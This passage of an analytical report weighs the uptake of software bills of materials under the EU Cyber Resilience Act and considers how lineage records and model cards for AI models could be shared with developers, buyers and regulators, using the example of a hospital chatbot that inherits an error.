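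Some results for small companies look odd. 23% of microenterprises and 25% of small enterprises reported having a mature, automated SBOM process, but only 6% of large ones did. Microenterprises and small enterprises together made up about 53 of the 334 respondents, and some of the microenterprises sell SBOM tools or services.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act has changed so far

Among respondents, 43% said the Act had "significantly accelerated" investment in SBOM tools and automation, 29% reported a moderate influence, and almost 20% said it had played no part. This is reasonable evidence that the law is affecting budgets before it applies, because many respondents probably knew why their organisation had bought a tool. Some may overstate the Act's influence, though, since a security manager who won a budget by citing it will naturally credit it.

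The survey cannot show that software became safer, because ENISA did not measure vulnerabilities or response times and had no comparison group of similar companies outside the Act's scope. The new tools may help companies more with producing SBOMs than with using them. Among respondents, 74% had at least partly automated SBOM generation, but only 51% had automated any of their vulnerability handling with SBOMs.

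ENISA expects 79% of organisations to be ready when the Act applies, but that forecast leaves little room for delay. It includes the 57% of respondents who expected to be ready within 18 months, a third of all respondents within 12 months and another 24% after that. The other 22 percentage points apparently come from respondents who said they needed two years or more, and the deadline was about two years away.

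Even full compliance would not guarantee that buyers receive more SBOMs, because manufacturers must provide them to authorities on request, not to customers.

### Why SBOMs don't reach buyers

One reason buyers may not see these records is that the industry has no standard way to deliver them. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) found this when they surveyed software developers, AI specialists and other practitioners for *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders*. Ward-chat's supplier might email its SBOM to the hospital's purchasing office, put it behind a customer login or pack it with the installation files. The security team might not see it in any of these cases.

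Weak demand gives suppliers little reason to make their SBOMs more useful, and customers who have never seen a useful SBOM are unlikely to ask for one. *S3C2 Summit 2023-11* (2024) reports that few participants at an industry meeting in November 2023 were asking their vendors for SBOMs. At a similar meeting of 18 practitioners sixteen months later, one participant had still received few requests from customers, although the company used SBOMs internally to track its components (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025).

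Buyers who do ask for an SBOM may not get one. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* describes a discussion among 12 people from six US government agencies. Some vendors had told participants they could not produce an SBOM. Others had sent a partial one, or had said a product contained open-source software without naming it. The vendors argued that an agency could not force them to provide a full SBOM without a direct government requirement. One participant had got results by relying on the size of their agency, but smaller agencies can't do that. Agencies could enforce a contract in court, but the group considered this a waste of public money.

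Suppliers also worry that an SBOM will reveal intellectual property or help attackers. In the 2022 survey by Xia and colleagues, 77% of the 65 respondents wanted access controls on SBOMs for proprietary software, and 60% wanted suppliers to share only part of the SBOM. This worry may be fading. At a meeting described by Lin and colleagues, a participant pointed out that tools are getting better at extracting the same information from a finished program, so withholding an SBOM hides less from a capable attacker.

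### Why buyers don't use the SBOMs they have

Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, interviewed 61 practitioners at nine companies with mature security groups in 2022 and 2023. They scored each company on 73 tasks, from 0 for "not started" to 1 for "fully adopted", in steps of 0.25. Delivering SBOMs to customers averaged 0.19. Using other companies' SBOMs averaged 0.03, which tied for the lowest score of all. That average is what nine companies produce if a single one scores 0.25:

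0.25 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.03

Only one of the nine companies had begun to try it. These interviews are now old, but the companies were leaders in the field, so most others were probably doing no better.

A shortage of skilled staff and good tools is part of the problem. In 2022, three-quarters of Xia and colleagues' respondents agreed that tools for using SBOMs were very limited. In 2025, the officials in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* thought that tools were close to producing good SBOMs, but one still found receiving them frustrating. The officials also said that an SBOM supplies only data, which an agency has to combine with other sources before it can act. The hospital would need a vulnerability database, an inventory of the computers that run each product, and somebody to sort the alerts, most of which may be false. In ENISA's survey, 29% of respondents called the lack of skilled staff a moderate challenge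 and 28% rated it one step higher.

Of 31 SBOM users who answered Stalnaker and colleagues, 11 used SBOMs every day and nine every week. But the researchers had looked for people who already worked with SBOMs, so these numbers don't show that regular use is common.

The other problem is that many organisations have not decided what an SBOM is for. Stalnaker and colleagues interviewed one person who imagined every vendor suddenly sending a large organisation accurate SBOMs, and asked, "what are you going to do with this?" The lack of a decided purpose helps explain why the Cyber Safety Review Board heard of no SBOM user who had searched one for Log4j.

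In *Why this whitepaper matters, and how to put it to work*, D'Amico, Wheeler and colleagues advise organisations to choose a business reason first, link each kind of finding to an action, and then measure whether they detect and fix problems sooner. Josh Bressers, a co-author, blames the common question "what can I do with it" on poor promotion of SBOMs, not on SBOMs themselves. That seems too generous, because better promotion would not help a hospital that receives incomplete lists and has nobody to check the alerts.

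Still, the advice is sound. The hospital could decide in advance to disconnect any product whose SBOM lists a component under active attack, and not to renew contracts for products built on abandoned libraries. The security team and the purchasing office would then each have a reason to open the file. Officials in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* also mentioned using SBOMs to find the components that changed in a new release and examine only those, instead of analysing the whole program again.

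Once buyers act on SBOMs, however, suppliers have a reason to make the SBOMs look better. One interviewee told Xia and colleagues that a release engineer might alter an SBOM at the last minute to keep the customer from rejecting the product. At a meeting that Lin and colleagues report, participants said some companies "greenwash" their SBOMs to suggest that their software has no security problems.

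Others at that meeting thought an SBOM could be valuable even if the buyer hardly reads it. They thought a supplier learns about its own product by making one, and a buyer learns something about the supplier's attitude to security from its willingness to share it. Both effects are plausible, but they depend on suppliers taking the exercise seriously, since a supplier that runs a free tool once and files the result learns very little.

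### Who would use a lineage record

For AI models, at least five groups might use a lineage record, and each would use it for a different decision:

| User | Decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer building on a model, such as the hobbyist | Whether to merge the conversation model at all | Parents, datasets and licences, before downloading |
| Deployer, such as the hospital | Whether to buy ward-chat, and what to test | The whole chain, including the writer model |
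| Incident responder | Which products to test or switch off | Names and hashes that a program can search across many suppliers |
| Regulator | Whether a developer has broken a rule | The record and the evidence behind it |
| Rights holder, such as a publisher | Whether to seek payment or go to court | Whether particular works were in the training data |

The decision is easiest for the developer. The hobbyist could have picked another model in minutes, whereas the hospital would have to replace a product that patients already use. A record that reaches developers early could therefore prevent a lot of later work.

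A survey of 20 AI practitioners by Stalnaker and colleagues provides some evidence of what developers want. For a model's record, 17 wanted a description of the training data and 13 wanted the dataset's version. For a dataset's record, 18 wanted its sources and 14 wanted its known or possible biases. Respondents thought such records could help people reproduce a model or find out that its training data was poisoned, biased or illegally obtained. But none of the 20 had heard of a bill-of-materials format for AI, so their answers were guesses about something they had never used.

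EU regulators have begun to request information from model providers. Incident responders would gain the most from a common format because they have to search many suppliers' records at once, but they cannot search records that suppliers don't share.

### Whether people read model cards

Model cards have existed for years, so they offer a hint of how people might treat lineage records. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none. The researchers compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, using 92 similar models as a control group.

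Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group, but by only 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, about the same as the controls' 2.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because they uploaded the batches only a week apart and the holiday, on 24 November, fell in the three weeks after each upload.

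Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people had read the cards carefully, because a longer card may make a model easier to find, or working example code may make it easier to run. For safety, it matters more whether a card ever persuades somebody not to use a model, which this experiment could not determine.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. Cards for the most-downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers. The two groups differed negligibly, if at all, in whether developers had named a training dataset. These are only correlations, and well-known developers may both write longer cards and attract more users. But the comparison gives no sign that naming training data attracts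 users.

Puhlfürß (2025) writes in *Model Cards Revisited* that the readers of model cards are often developers who want to check that their systems comply with laws and standards. This is plausible, but the study analysed guidelines and model cards, not readers' behaviour. Such readers may also find little that helps them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that cards focus on how developers made a model and do too little for the people who reuse, evaluate or regulate it.

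AI documentation faces obstacles similar to those for SBOMs. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 empirical studies of their use. The studies found that people lacked incentives and resources, and that the documentation fitted poorly into their existing work.

### Public records

Public records suit model lineage well because many developers in a chain have no customers. If a hobbyist gives away a merged model and doesn't know that a hospital uses it, a public page is the only realistic way for information to pass between them. Publishers and incident responders could search the same pages, even if they haven't bought anything.

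The main objection to disclosure is that it reveals trade secrets. This objection is stronger for AI than for ordinary software, because outsiders can often work out ordinary software's components anyway. If the start-up publishes that it bought its dialogues from the writer model's owner, competitors can copy its method. The start-up therefore has the strongest reason to hide the one link in its model's lineage that the hospital cannot discover any other way.

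Privacy is another objection, which AI practitioners raised with Stalnaker and colleagues, but it applies mainly to records of individual items.

### Records for customers

A supplier that shares its records only with customers, instead of posting them publicly, can require those customers to keep the contents confidential and can answer their questions. Most of the SBOM practitioners surveyed by Xia and colleagues preferred this arrangement for proprietary software.

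It works best for a buyer with bargaining power and a short supply chain. The hospital is a customer of ward-chat's supplier, but neither is a customer of the start-up. Judging by ENISA's figures, even direct customers seldom receive anything unless a contract requires it. Confidentiality can also prevent two hospitals from comparing records and noticing that different products descend from the same faulty dialogues.

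### Records for regulators

A regulator can demand evidence that a developer would never publish, such as invoices for the 50,000 dialogues, and can punish false statements. It could also compare records from competing companies without showing any company another's records. Disclosure to a regulator is probably the best arrangement for real trade secrets.

The drawback is that the hospital learns nothing unless the regulator acts. If authorities see records only on request, they may not have the right ones when somebody discovers a defect. A regulator could reduce this problem by running a lookup service. The hospital would submit the hash of its model file and learn whether the model descends from anything listed as defective, without learning the start-up's recipe. The regulator would have to collect records in advance, including from hobbyists in other countries, which would be difficult.

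Different audiences can see different fields. One practitioner suggested to Stalnaker and colleagues that SBOMs should come in levels with different amounts of data. For the conversation model, the public level could name the base model, the writer model and the version of the dialogues, while the start-up could keep its prompts, filters and training settings for the regulator. The start-up would still lose some secrecy, but if it told the public only that the dialogues were "synthetic", no one could use that information to search for models trained on the writer model's output.

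### The burden on small developers

A requirement to publish even a few fields burdens a small developer proportionally more than a large one. In ENISA's survey, 16% of microenterprises relied on manual work to make SBOMs, compared with about 11% of all respondents. The detailed model cards in the experiment by Liang and colleagues took an average of 40 minutes each. At that rate, a hobbyist who published 100 merged models a year would spend about 67 hours on cards, which is a lot of unpaid work. A short lineage entry would take much less time, and almost none if the merging program wrote it automatically.

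Legal liability might discourage small developers more than the work of documentation. A lawyer whom Stalnaker and colleagues interviewed warned that making people certify their SBOMs as complete or correct would make them afraid to produce any. This is one person's opinion, but it applies to a hobbyist who cannot check what the start-up wrote about its dialogues. A rule could require the hobbyist to name both parent models accurately without making the hobbyist responsible for the parents' records.

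Exempting small developers completely would leave the hospital with very little information about the model's lineage, because only small developers introduced the painkiller error and passed it on before ward-chat's supplier downloaded the model.
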